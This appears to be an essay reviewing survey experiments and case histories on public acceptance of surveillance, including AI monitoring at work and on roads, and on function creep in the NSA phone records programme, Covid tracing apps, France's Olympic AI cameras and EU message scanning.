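The studies used different questions and scales, but expressing their results in standard deviations allows a rough comparison. The figures below for the 2022 German experiment, Pew and the National Policing Institute were converted from points.

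| Change in what people read | Study | Effect on support, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided messages about plate readers | National Policing Institute | about 0.06 and 0.09 |
| An anti-terrorism purpose added | Pew, 2013 | about +0.2 |
| Recent attacks mentioned | Ziller and Helbling | +0.26 to +0.48 |
| Terrorism instead of disinformation as the threat | Oomens and colleagues | +0.50 |
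| Court approval added | Pew, 2013 | about +0.26 |
| Only potential criminals affected | Ziller and Helbling | +0.21 to +0.36 |
| Suspects instead of every citizen | *Security vs. civil liberties* | about +0.4 |
| A few Dutch residents instead of thousands | Oomens and colleagues | +0.24 |
| Irrelevant data destroyed | Oomens and colleagues | +0.21 |

Adding a single limit on monitoring raises acceptance about as much as giving a single protective reason. The largest gains from a reason came from differences in facts rather than wording, since one text reported real deaths and another described an operation against a different enemy. Messages about a system that Americans already knew well had the smallest effect. The Dutch figures may be somewhat inflated, because people who read six similar scenarios in a row are likely to notice what changes between them.

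One advantage of limits is that officials can combine several of them. A police department gains nothing by repeating that its cameras find missing children, but it can restrict who may search the records, delete them after a week and hire an outside auditor. In Ziller and Helbling's experiment, a text that combined recent attacks with a narrow target would have raised support by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, if the two effects can be added together.

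A limit also brings the system closer to what people approve of when they hear it described as protective. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 88.3% of respondents accepted using plate readers to search for missing children, but only 34.6% supported police use of the readers in their community. At least 53.7% therefore accepted this protective use but did not support the cameras. This is reasonable, because cameras that can find a kidnapped child can also record every car parked near a protest. Only a third wanted police to end existing programmes, and 44.8% wanted them to continue with new restrictions.

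A police department could respond by saying more often that its cameras find missing children, or by allowing searches only for missing people and violent crime and letting an auditor read the search logs. The message and the rule may look alike in a questionnaire because respondents can't check either. But if an officer looks up a former girlfriend, the rule makes that search a violation that the auditor can find. Without the rule, residents would have to learn about it from a newspaper, if at all. The auditor's report may reduce support for the department in the short run, so a police chief who cares only about next month's poll has a reason to prefer the message.

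## Whether it matters that the watcher is an AI

Residents might prefer monitoring by software because a police officer could use the system to look up a former girlfriend. But they might prefer an officer, who can tell that a driver circling the block is looking for parking. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly in workplaces, and have found some support for each. People's reactions seem to depend at least as much on what the monitoring leads to as on whether a person or software does it.

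### Feedback that informs and feedback that controls

Much of this research draws on self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. Its central concept is autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own. People can act intentionally without feeling autonomous. For example, a typist who speeds up because her boss counts keystrokes does so intentionally, but she feels that she has to.

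The theory distinguishes informational feedback, which helps people do something better and leaves them to decide how to use it, from controlling feedback, which pushes them towards a particular result. The same device can give either kind. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, use the example of a smartwatch that counts how far its owner moves each day. If she wants to get fitter, the count helps her. If her insurer uses the count to set her premium, she has to move in ways the watch records, and a bike ride it misses costs her money.

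In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (1987), Deci and Ryan reviewed experiments on intrinsic motivation (the willingness to do something for its own sake). Video surveillance lowered intrinsic motivation in children and college students. People who expected an evaluation also lost interest in the task, even when the evaluation turned out positive.

Small changes in wording had similar effects. In one experiment, students solved puzzles for a $3 reward. Those who were told that they had done well "just as you should" were less motivated afterwards than those who were told only that they had done well. In another, six- and seven-year-olds had to keep neat while painting. They stayed as interested as children without rules if the adult avoided commanding language and acknowledged that they might not feel like being neat. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that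 people will respond better to a description of monitoring that stresses help than to one that stresses requirements. But these experiments measured interest in puzzles and painting, so they are only weak evidence about whether people would approve of a camera.

The theory doesn't settle whether people feel less autonomous when an algorithm monitors them or when a human does. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, argue that human observers reduce autonomy more, because people change their behaviour to avoid being judged badly, and software doesn't judge them. Schlund and Zitek expect the opposite. People tend to think that algorithms ignore context, so they may feel they have to behave in ways that the software cannot misread. One student whose exams were monitored by software described trying to sit "like a mannequin".

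### Complaints about an algorithm

In the first of Schlund and Zitek's four experiments, 107 Americans recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomous under the AI (2.81 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and more inclined to criticise, avoid or game the monitoring (3.54 against 2.93). This is weak evidence that the AI itself made the difference, because the two memories differ in other ways. For example, someone who recalls exam software and then a friendly manager is also comparing an exam with a job.

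In the second experiment, 157 students worked in groups on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored each group. The feed was an ordinary Zoom account. After three minutes, every group received the same message, that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then listed attractions for the park alone. Afterwards, 25 of the 81 students monitored by the supposed AI (30.9%) criticised the surveillance, compared with 5 of the 76 monitored by the assistant (6.6%). The students monitored by the supposed AI also listed fewer attractions, 6.07 on average against 8.37.

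Students had reason to call the AI inaccurate, since its message had nothing to do with their group's performance. The human assistant's message was just as inaccurate but drew far fewer complaints. Schlund and Zitek would expect this, because people tend to overestimate how well other humans understand them. But the assistant had also dropped in to speak to the group, while the AI feed stayed on the call throughout and delivered its message in writing.

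A third experiment, with 117 participants, removed those differences by having both watchers stay on the call as a name without video and send written messages. Participants watched by the AI again felt less autonomous (3.91 against 4.61) and listed fewer attractions (6.18 against 7.74). Seven of the 60 participants watched by the AI criticised the surveillance, compared with none of the 57 watched by the assistant. This gap of 12 percentage points was half as large as before. The decrease could be due to chance, or the AI's constant presence and written message may have caused part of the earlier gap.

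Schlund and Zitek treat both the complaints and the shorter lists as resistance. Lower autonomy statistically explained the complaints but not the shorter lists, so the students may have written less because they found it harder to concentrate, as Schlund and Zitek acknowledge.

### When the purpose is to help

Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment varied the purpose of the monitoring as well as the watcher. They asked 814 Americans to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analyses a sample of their calls. An algorithm or a human analysed the calls, either to evaluate the participants' performance or to give them feedback to help them improve. Participants then rated their intention to quit on a scale from 1 to 7.

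| Who analyses the calls | To evaluate | To help the worker develop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.20 | 4.34 | −0.86 |
| Human | 4.92 | 4.55 | −0.37 |

The helpful purpose lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points when the watcher was an algorithm and by 0.37 when it was a human. The difference (the interaction) is 0.49 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.94, calculated from the published standard deviations. The helpful purpose therefore probably has a larger effect when the watcher is an algorithm, but the extra reduction could be tiny or close to a full point.

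The experiment gives only weak evidence that people would rather quit than work under an algorithm. When the purpose was evaluation, the intention to quit was 0.28 points higher for the algorithm, and when it was development, 0.21 points lower. Either gap could be chance. Averaged over the two purposes, replacing the human with an algorithm made almost no difference. Averaged over the two watchers, the helpful purpose lowered the intention to quit by about 0.6 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. (The paper gives 0.76 standard deviations for the purpose, which is the sum of the two changes and not their average.)

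That is about twice the effect of Pew's anti-terrorism phrase, but Pew's phrase only gave a reason for a programme that otherwise stayed the same. In the call centre, the purpose also determined what the company did with the recordings, and workers have less to fear from a bad call if it is used only for feedback. The experiment came closer to comparing two rules than two descriptions. It also tested a promise to help people with their work, while a protective frame usually promises to prevent harm. Often the person protected is not the one being monitored, as when police use drivers' number plates to find a missing child.

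Participants also only imagined the job, and it is easier to say you would quit than to give up a salary. All four averages were still on the unfavourable side of the scale, above its midpoint of 4, so the helpful purpose made the monitoring less unpleasant but not welcome. The samples were American, and the studies predate ChatGPT.

Schlund and Zitek doubt that a developmental purpose suits every system, citing facial recognition that looks for unethical behaviour. They also warn of a backlash if an employer describes monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people. The experiments on disclosure in China and Russia suggest that workers who discovered this function creep would react badly.

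### Why some people prefer the machine

In Raveendhran and Fast's five experiments, participants accepted tracking at work more readily when technology did all of it than when humans were involved. They expected less negative judgement from technology alone, and therefore more autonomy. The preference held when the stated purpose, the kind of behaviour tracked and the participant's relation to the human tracker changed. These results contradict the idea that people generally dislike algorithmic watchers.

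The papers disagree partly because the algorithm does different things with the information. Raveendhran and Fast argue that technology appeals to people because no human sees their behaviour. In Schlund and Zitek's experiments, the algorithm also evaluates people, who cannot explain themselves to it. When the purpose was development, Schlund and Zitek's participants leaned slightly towards the algorithm, as Raveendhran and Fast would predict, though not by enough to rule out chance. The two papers still don't fully agree, since Raveendhran and Fast found that the stated purpose made no such difference. A better test would vary separately whether a human sees the data and whether the result has consequences.

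In many real systems, software flags a call, a car or a chatbot conversation and a person then reviews it, so neither result applies neatly to these systems. The people watched may fear both that the software will misread them and that the reviewer will think badly of them.

People can also react less strongly to an AI. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people do repeated production tasks in a workplace built in the video game Minecraft, under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination. The AI systematically gave lower performance ratings, which reduced wages by 40%. Workers remained as motivated as before and did not find their treatment less fair. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional response to evaluation by an AI, and warn that it could allow "silent exploitation".

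Schlund and Zitek's students complained about the AI, while the workers in Dong and colleagues' Minecraft study stayed calm when an AI cut their pay. The tasks were very different, and the students could criticise the surveillance on a form that invited comments. But the Minecraft result is a reason not to read too much into a lack of protest. An employer who replaces supervisors with software and hears fewer complaints may have found a system that workers prefer, or one that treats them worse without making them angry.

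### AI cameras in China, Europe and the United States

Road cameras have an obvious protective purpose, and drivers and pedestrians can't easily avoid them. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 601 of 720 responses to an online survey, about 200 each from China, Europe and the United States. Each respondent rated three systems. In the conventional one, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI analyses it and passes information to security officers. The third adds public shaming, in which facial recognition identifies people who break traffic rules and a roadside screen displays their photo, name and ID. The table gives average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7.

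| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis and public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in Europe, the United States and China accepted conventional cameras about equally. Adding AI lowered acceptance by 0.93 points in Europe and 1.12 in the United States, but made no significant difference in China. Both drops are larger than the effect of any single feature in the Dutch intelligence experiment, which also used a seven-point scale.

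But the AI system and the conventional one differed in more than who was watching. Human operators looked for accidents, while the AI also looked for rule violations and identified information about vehicles and pedestrians. Europeans who rated the AI system lower may have objected to the extra enforcement, and might also have objected if human officers had done it. Rating the systems together probably also made the difference between them stand out more.

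Europeans and Americans also thought that AI cameras would do less for road safety. Their ratings of the system's ability to reduce accidents and increase safety fell by 0.31 points in Europe and 0.50 in the United States, while perceived risk from the data rose by 0.76 and 0.86. In the threshold model, this means they expected the AI to remove less of the danger and minded its presence more. A transport department that calls AI cameras a safety upgrade would have to persuade these people that the cameras make roads safer.

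Public shaming was the least accepted system everywhere, but Chinese respondents still rated it 4.77, above the midpoint. They preferred AI without shaming by a small but significant margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people are more used to AI in daily life, though they did not test this. Guarded answers could also explain why the ratings differed so little between systems. The sample, recruited partly through participants' own contacts, doesn't represent any of the three regions.

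### Safety and wellbeing at work

Employers have a strong protective case for some monitoring, such as smart helmets that can detect harmful gases and signs of fatigue before an accident happens. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) tested how people judge a job when an AI does this monitoring. A representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults read about otherwise identical workplaces that introduced human safety supervisors, AI-only monitoring or a combination. The purpose was safety in all three, so the experiment isolates the effect of who is watching better than the road-camera survey does.

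The effects were small. Compared with human supervision, AI-only monitoring lowered expected job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, the meaningfulness of the work by 0.11 and its perceived value to society by 0.10. With about 720 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.1. Respondents thought the AI would improve safety as much as human supervisors would, but that it respected workers' privacy and dignity less. Their view of a fair wage hardly changed, which suggests they did not see AI monitoring as a hardship that deserves much compensation.

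Human supervisors did not soften the effect of the AI, although Nikolova expected them to. The combined system lowered job satisfaction by 0.12 standard deviations and the other two ratings by about as much as the AI alone. People apparently reacted to the presence of the AI even when a human was involved, which is a common answer to worries about automated monitoring. However, they were rating a job from a description, and a worker who can appeal to a supervisor after a false alarm might come to value the supervisor.

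Safety is much more popular than monitoring when pollsters ask about them separately. Eurobarometer surveyed 26,415 people across the EU in spring 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reprints the English questions, which are identical except for the use they name. Of the respondents, 67% viewed digital technologies, including AI, positively for "improving workers' safety and security". According to Euronews (2025), 31% did so for "monitoring workers" and 36% for assessing their performance.

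The 36-point gap between safety and monitoring is not a framing effect, because some safety technology, such as gas detectors and robots that lift heavy loads, doesn't monitor anyone. But a helmet that measures fatigue is both safety and monitoring technology. An employer could introduce it as safety equipment, and a manager could later use its readings to decide whom to promote.

The loss of context that Schlund and Zitek describe also matters to people who already work under algorithms. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, three times. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the platform less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. The links with trust and fairness were stronger among those who felt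 the system took their work out of context. The data are correlational, so workers who already distrust a platform may notice its surveillance more.

Students make the same objection to software that watches them during exams and flags supposed cheating. Schlund and Zitek cite complaints, protests and lawsuits, and quote a student who feared the software would flag natural movements. A university can present such software as protection for honest students, but honest students who fidget fear being falsely accused. The monitoring is also controlling in Deci and Ryan's sense, because its only possible result for the student is a penalty.

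Wellbeing software comes closer to informational feedback. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes an application that records people's computer activity at work, combines it with their own reports of how they feel, and gives them feedback on their wellbeing. In a first phase, 17 participants supplied data for its models. The paper warns that the same records can be used for workplace surveillance, and that employees cannot consent as freely because their employer has power over them. An employee may find her stress score useful if only she can see it, but if her manager can see it too, she has a reason to report that she feels fine.

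Many employees don't know enough about the monitoring to tell which situation they are in. In the Eurobarometer survey, 49% of people in work said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies to manage workplace activities, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation of the benefits, the drawbacks and their rights.

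## What happened to monitoring adopted after crises

Survey experiments last a few minutes, but the monitoring they cover can run for decades. Fear makes people somewhat more willing to give up privacy. The fear usually fades, but a database or law stays until somebody ends it. Four measures that governments justified by citing a danger are well documented because they became controversial: the American collection of phone records after September 2001, the Covid-tracing systems of Singapore and China, and the AI cameras France introduced for the 2024 Olympics. These cases can show how monitoring spreads, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does.

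### American phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, so that analysts could find unknown terrorists by looking at who called whom. From 2006 the government based this collection on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress had passed weeks after the attacks. Section 215 let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government persuaded a secret court that everybody's call records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need.

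The court allowed analysts to search only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism and required the NSA to delete records after five years. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on an automatic alert list had met the first requirement. The public learned about the programme and the breach only in 2013.

The NSA's bulk collection of phone records was rule-breaking more than function creep, since the agency was still looking for terrorists. A federal privacy board that reviewed the programme in January 2014 found no sign that officials were using the records for political ends, and no case in which the programme had changed the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. But the government did stretch its legal power, which Congress had granted for relevant records, to collect all of them.

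Public approval fell as more details came out. Pew found 50% approving of the government's data collection in July 2013 and 40% in January 2014, when 53% disapproved. Each poll had about 1,500 respondents, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In a later Pew survey, summarised in FCW's *When Americans approve of government surveillance*, 61% of those asked said they had become less confident that the programmes served the public interest, and 37% said they had become more confident. The 2013 and 2014 polls are better evidence, because people remember their past opinions badly.

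The courts and Congress then curtailed the programme within a month. Swire's *A Historical Primer for This Week's Judicial and Congressional Actions* recounts that a federal appeals court ruled on 7 May 2015 that the programme "exceeds the scope of what Congress has authorized". Six days later the House voted 338 to 88 for the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. Congress passed the law after Section 215 had lapsed for a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions*.

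The ban's sponsors also created a narrower call-records programme to win the support of the intelligence agencies, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* by POGO, an American watchdog group. That programme ran into legal and logistical trouble. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that collects declassified documents, quotes a senior intelligence official's verdict: "The candle is not worth the flame." The NSA stopped using the programme in 2019. Section 215 itself expired on 15 March 2020 after lawmakers failed to agree on wider reforms, as the digital-rights group EFF reported. The Congressional Research Service notes that the old powers still applied to investigations that had begun before the expiry.

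By 2026 the argument had moved to Section 702, a 2008 power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. This collection also includes messages from Americans who write to them. Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, described Congress postponing the power's expiry for months. Tucker (2026), in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, reported on 12 June that attempts at another extension had failed, with opposition from both parties, although officials credited the power with preventing terrorist attacks. CBS News (2026), in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, noted a debate over what a lapse would mean in practice. The effect is uncertain partly because the surveillance court approves the collection for a year at a time, and an approval can outlast the law.

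### Singapore's tracing app

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app on 20 March 2020. Phones running it exchanged Bluetooth signals so health officials could find people who had been near somebody with Covid. A companion system, SafeEntry, recorded which buildings people entered. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the app, said its data was "purely for contact tracing".

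The app was voluntary at first, but the government made high take-up a condition for relaxing Covid restrictions and announced that venues would eventually require it. By early January 2021, nearly 80% of residents had the app or a small device that did the same job.

On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. This required no new law or change to the software, because the Criminal Procedure Code already let the police demand data of any kind. Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he had not had this code in mind when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power in a murder case.

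Parliament responded in February 2021 by limiting police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data now risked up to two years in prison. Residents had more protection than they'd had a month earlier, though still less than the minister had promised.

Take-up rose above 90% in 2021, but this is weak evidence of what residents thought of the broken promise. By then most public places would not admit people without the app or the device, so even residents who were furious needed one to buy groceries.

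The government closed both systems in February 2023 and deleted their data, except for the records in the murder case, which the police kept for possible further legal proceedings.

### China's health codes

Hangzhou introduced a health code in February 2020, and about 200 Chinese cities had one within weeks. An app gave each resident a green, yellow or red code based on their risk of infection, and guards checked it at stations, shops and housing blocks. Officials presented the codes as a way to reopen the economy without spreading the virus. No dedicated national law specified who could change a person's colour or when the system would end.

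Local officials soon proposed other uses. In May 2020 Hangzhou's health authority suggested a permanent score that would include residents' sleep, drinking and smoking. That September, Suzhou added a "civility code" to reward good behaviour. Both ideas drew widespread criticism online, and Suzhou shelved its code within days.

In 2022 officials used the health codes to stop a protest. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen their customers' savings in April, and in June depositors set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many found that their codes had turned red. The city's investigators reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were not in Zhengzhou. The officials needed little more than a list of names to do this. The city disciplined five officials, and the national health authority told local governments not to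 change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic.

No reliable polls tracked Chinese opinion before and after the scandal. The closest evidence is Chen and Zhan's experiment, in which reading about this and other cases of repression modestly lowered support for phone tracking.

In December 2022 China's national government stopped requiring health codes in most places and closed a separate app that recorded which cities people had visited. Guangdong shut down its health-code service two months later. Shanghai dropped the infection rating but kept its code as a general pass, so people continued to show it for public services such as transport and hospitals.

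### France's Olympic cameras

France passed its law of 19 May 2023 to prepare for a possible terrorist attack on the Paris Olympics, not in response to an attack or epidemic. The law allowed software to analyse live footage from existing cameras and drones at large sporting and cultural events. The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by members of the French upper house, lists the eight things the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, fallen people, overcrowding, sudden crowd movements, intruders and people or vehicles going the wrong way.

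The law started with more limits than any of the other three measures. It banned facial recognition and the linking of footage to other databases. A prefect, the government's local representative, had to authorise each use for up to a month at a time. A human had to remain in control, the data protection authority carried out inspections, and the trial would end on 31 March 2025. In May 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews laws against the French constitution, let the trial go ahead.

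The Sénat's review reports 47 deployments at about 30 events, using some 800 cameras. The software spotted intruders, wrong-way movement and overcrowding reasonably well, but fires and people on the ground very badly. Staff acted on its alerts eight times, once for the Paris police and seven times for the railway company SNCF. The senators cautioned that an alert can be useful without anyone leaving the control room. All four organisations that used the software wanted to keep it or continue the trial.

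The senators concluded that these results were too limited to justify either making the cameras permanent or abandoning them. Most events had lasted only two or three days, and thousands of police were on the streets during the Games, so the software had little chance to prove useful. They recommended a longer trial outside major events. This is sound reasoning about an experiment, but it also made the failure to show results the argument for a wider trial.

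| Date | Decision | End date of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Law on the 2024 Games | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | Constitutional judges strike out an extension | Trial stays closed |
| March 2026 | Law on the 2030 Winter Games | 31 December 2027 |
| June 2026 | A National Assembly committee rejects a further extension | 31 December 2027 |
| July 2026 | The government wins the extension back | 2030, once the law passes |
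| August 2026 | Constitutional judges uphold most of the law | 2030 |

The judges objected on procedural grounds in April 2025. Parliament had attached the extension to a bill on transport security, and La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, cited their ruling that the extension had no direct or indirect link to that bill. The trial therefore had no legal basis for almost a year.

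When a committee of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, discussed the bill for the 2030 Games, one deputy pointed out that the proposed extension of the monitoring experiment would end before the Games began. The deputy thought this was reasonable because an experiment should not drag on. A few months later, the government asked to extend the experiment to 2030.

Two left-wing deputies, K/Bidi and Faucillon, persuaded the committee to reject that request with *Amendement N° CL513* (2026). They argued that the trial had gone badly, citing software that mistook street furniture and homeless people for abandoned luggage. The government reversed that decision with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026). According to its explanatory note, the purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people. But the amendment extended the scope to political events, such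 as summits, and buildings at risk, such as tourist sites, which the interior minister would list.

The cameras, previously covered by an Olympic law, now fall under a general public-order law known as Ripost, which also cracks down on unauthorised raves and street stunts. Constitutional judges upheld most of Ripost on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that permission for the new sites can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists. The group calls this a "strategy of small steps".

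Whether this is function creep depends on how one describes the system's original purpose. If it was preventing terrorism, the purpose has not changed, and only the system's locations and duration have expanded. But the senators had described the purpose as directly tied to organising the Games, which would not cover a tourist site in 2029.

Few of the people filmed knew enough about the software to have an opinion on it. The official evaluation committee found the notices about it too discreet for the public to understand it, and the authorities held no public meetings. A poll of passengers at a Paris station in 2024 would have reached many who had never heard of the software.

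### How function creep works

The cases share a mechanism, and a little arithmetic helps to explain it. Suppose an agency is considering a new use for monitoring, such as solving burglaries. Let *B* be the benefit to the agency, *K* the cost of building the system, *M* the extra cost of this use, and *P* the price of getting caught, meaning the chance that the public finds out multiplied by the damage if it does. Starting from nothing, the agency goes ahead only when

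*B* > *K* + *M* + *P*

Once a crisis has paid for the system, *K* has already been spent, and the condition becomes

*B* > *M* + *P*

With *K* = 10 and *M* = *P* = 1, a use worth 3 to the agency is enough to justify borrowing a system but not building one.

The infrastructure therefore comes first. Agence France-Presse's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) reports that the city has installed more than 5,000 cameras since 2024 and has now switched on AI facial recognition across the network. In France, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) investigates Toulouse's test of controversial video software. It quotes an assurance that the system could already pick out a wanted person from a photo as they passed a street camera, if the law one day allowed this in a terrorism case. The only obstacle is French law, which still bans this use for the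 trial's cameras.

Second, the new use takes little money or effort. The French trial cost about €0.9 million, or roughly €1,100 for each of its 800 cameras, because the police, railways and city of Cannes already owned the cameras. In Zhengzhou, the new use required only changing a colour in a database, and in Singapore it required only a police request under an existing law.

Third, end dates limit monitoring less than they appear to. They do force a decision. Section 215 lapsed when lawmakers failed to agree on an extension, and the French trial stayed closed for almost a year after judges struck down an extension. But the agencies that use a system take part in every renewal debate, and the people it monitors mostly don't. Monitoring can also continue past the date in the law, as the American exception for older investigations and the French extensions show.

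People are more willing to accept monitoring with an end date, which gives governments a reason to promise one whether or not they expect to keep the promise. In *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan*, Garrett, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,000 people in April 2020 about three kinds of phone tracing. Between 67% and 73% accepted each kind, including a compulsory one that the government could use to fine or arrest people who broke lockdown. Acceptance rose to between 77% and 82% when the data would be deleted after six months.

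That gain of about 10 points is probably too high. Garrett and colleagues asked only people who had just said no about the deletion rule, so the rule could only raise acceptance, and some people may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. They also excluded 2,175 people who had misunderstood the description, although including them made no meaningful difference. Still, a government that promises deletion gains support immediately, when fear is high and the public is attentive, while any consequences for breaking the promise come years later.

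Finally, *P* stays low when few people notice how monitoring is used. The NSA's phone programme ran for almost 12 years before a leak exposed it. Singapore's contradiction lasted less than a year because a minister revealed it in answer to a question from a member of parliament. Exposure raised *P* in both countries, and lawmakers then narrowed what officials could do.

The same arithmetic suggests that extending a system no longer takes a crisis, and recent AI monitoring fits that. No attack prompted the Ripost law, and Hong Kong presented its cameras from the start as a tool against ordinary crime. New Orleans police had received live facial recognition alerts from a privately run camera network for about two years when their chief paused them in April 2025, over doubts that they complied with a city ordinance. The next month, inmates escaped from the city's jail and the network helped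 to find some of them. Council members then debated legalising live alerts. The escape gave supporters a protective argument for monitoring that already existed.

### Measures that ended

Governments shut down most of the best-known tracing systems, so function creep is not inevitable. Australia released its COVIDSafe app in April 2020. A law passed the next month made it a crime to use the data for anything but contact tracing and required the government to delete the data when the app was no longer needed. The government retired the app in August 2022, after it had found only two infected people whom manual tracing had missed. New Zealand wound down its tracer app around the end of 2022, and Hong Kong stopped requiring its LeaveHomeSafe app in December 2022.

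A deletion deadline does not rule out other uses of monitoring data. From May 2021 people in Taiwan texted a code to a government number before entering a public place, and phone companies deleted the messages after 28 days. Within weeks a judge revealed that police had tried to use such location data in a criminal case. The scheme ended in April 2022, after people had sent more than 4.77 billion messages.

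Indonesia instead turned its tracing app, PeduliLindungi, into SatuSehat, a national platform for health records. This change of purpose was relatively open, and many patients may find the new service useful.

A strict law helped in Australia and Singapore, but it can't be the whole explanation, because China had no such law and its codes also stopped rating people. The apps all needed millions of people to scan a code or carry a phone every day, which annoyed customers and businesses and kept the monitoring visible. When people stopped, the apps had little data left for another agency to use. The pandemic also had a recognisable end, while no government can announce that terrorism is over. SatuSehat fits this account, because health records are worth keeping after the scanning stops. Unlike tracing apps, cameras need nothing from the people they film, and they become more useful as software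 improves.

The NSA's phone programme is the hard case to explain, because Congress closed it even though it was invisible, demanded nothing of the public and was aimed at a threat with no end. Closing it took a leak, a court defeat, an expiry date that forced a vote, and a privacy board that could find no case in which the records had mattered. The French trial also had weak results and an expiry date, but there was no scandal, and its users asked for more time.

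### Whether support fades with the threat

Repeated surveys can show whether public attitudes change as a crisis recedes. Since 2004, Pew has asked Americans whether they worry more that anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much or that they do too little to protect the country.

| Poll | Recent events | Too far on civil liberties | Not far enough to protect the country |
|---|---|---|---|
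| July 2004 | | 29% | 49% |
| January 2010 | Failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day | 27% | 58% |
| October 2010 | | 32% | 47% |
| July 2013 | Snowden's disclosures | 47% | 35% |
| September 2014 | Islamic State's murder of American journalists | 35% | 50% |
| December 2015 | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 28% | 56% |

Support for protection fell by 11 points in the nine months after the failed bombing, which fits the idea that it fades with the threat. Snowden's disclosures later put civil liberties ahead, but two years after them, attacks had pushed the answers almost back to where they stood in January 2010. The question covers every anti-terrorism policy, from airport searches to wiretaps, so it measures general mood rather than acceptance of any one programme.

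Pew also found that in September 2001, after the attacks, 55% said Americans would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011, the share was 40%. Davis's surveys showed that trust in government fell much faster.

The pandemic evidence covers a much shorter period. In surveys by Alsan and colleagues, people became less willing to give up rights as their worry eased in the spring of 2020. Garrett and colleagues found no such change in Taiwan, where answers were nearly the same across four samples taken a week apart. Their participants' sense of danger did not change either, so the result is consistent with acceptance following the threat. The study does not show what people would have said once the danger had passed.

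Because opinion swings like this, the date of a renewal vote can matter as much as the arguments. Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015, when the disclosures were still recent, and the NSA ended it on 28 November. Four days later, a married couple inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Some senators demanded that the programme be restored, and the December poll suggests that much of the public was receptive, but this would have required a new law, which Congress did not pass.

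## Private messages and chatbot conversations scanned for harm

Bulk phone records collection and health codes began with emergencies. Lawmakers and companies have justified scanning private messages, photos and chatbot conversations by pointing to ongoing dangers. Child sexual abuse images circulate online every day, and a few people tell a chatbot about violence they are planning. The public heard competing descriptions of each scanning system, but people were not randomly assigned to hear them, so these cases cannot isolate the effect of a protective frame. They can still show which objections people raised and what lawmakers and companies then changed.

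### The EU's message-scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse. Opponents call it Chat Control, which frames it as control rather than protection. Email, chat and other online services would have to assess and reduce the risk that abusers use them. If this failed, the authorities could order a service to detect abuse images and grooming, in which an adult befriends a child to abuse them. The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

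Software can find abuse images that the police already know by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, with the fingerprints of those images. Detecting new images or grooming requires an AI classifier, a program that estimates from patterns whether a picture or conversation is abusive. A classifier makes more mistakes than hash matching and might flag a family's beach photo.

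The European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023) reports an online survey of 26,270 adults in all 27 EU countries. The questionnaire began with an explanation that police use companies' reports to stop abuse, rescue children and bring perpetrators to justice. Among respondents, 78% supported the proposed law and 13% opposed it. Support was 89% for tools that find known abuse images, 85% for AI that finds new ones and 84% for AI that finds grooming. For messages such as email and chat, 87% supported detection "in case of a significant risk of child sexual abuse on a specific platform", and 83% supported it for encrypted messages.

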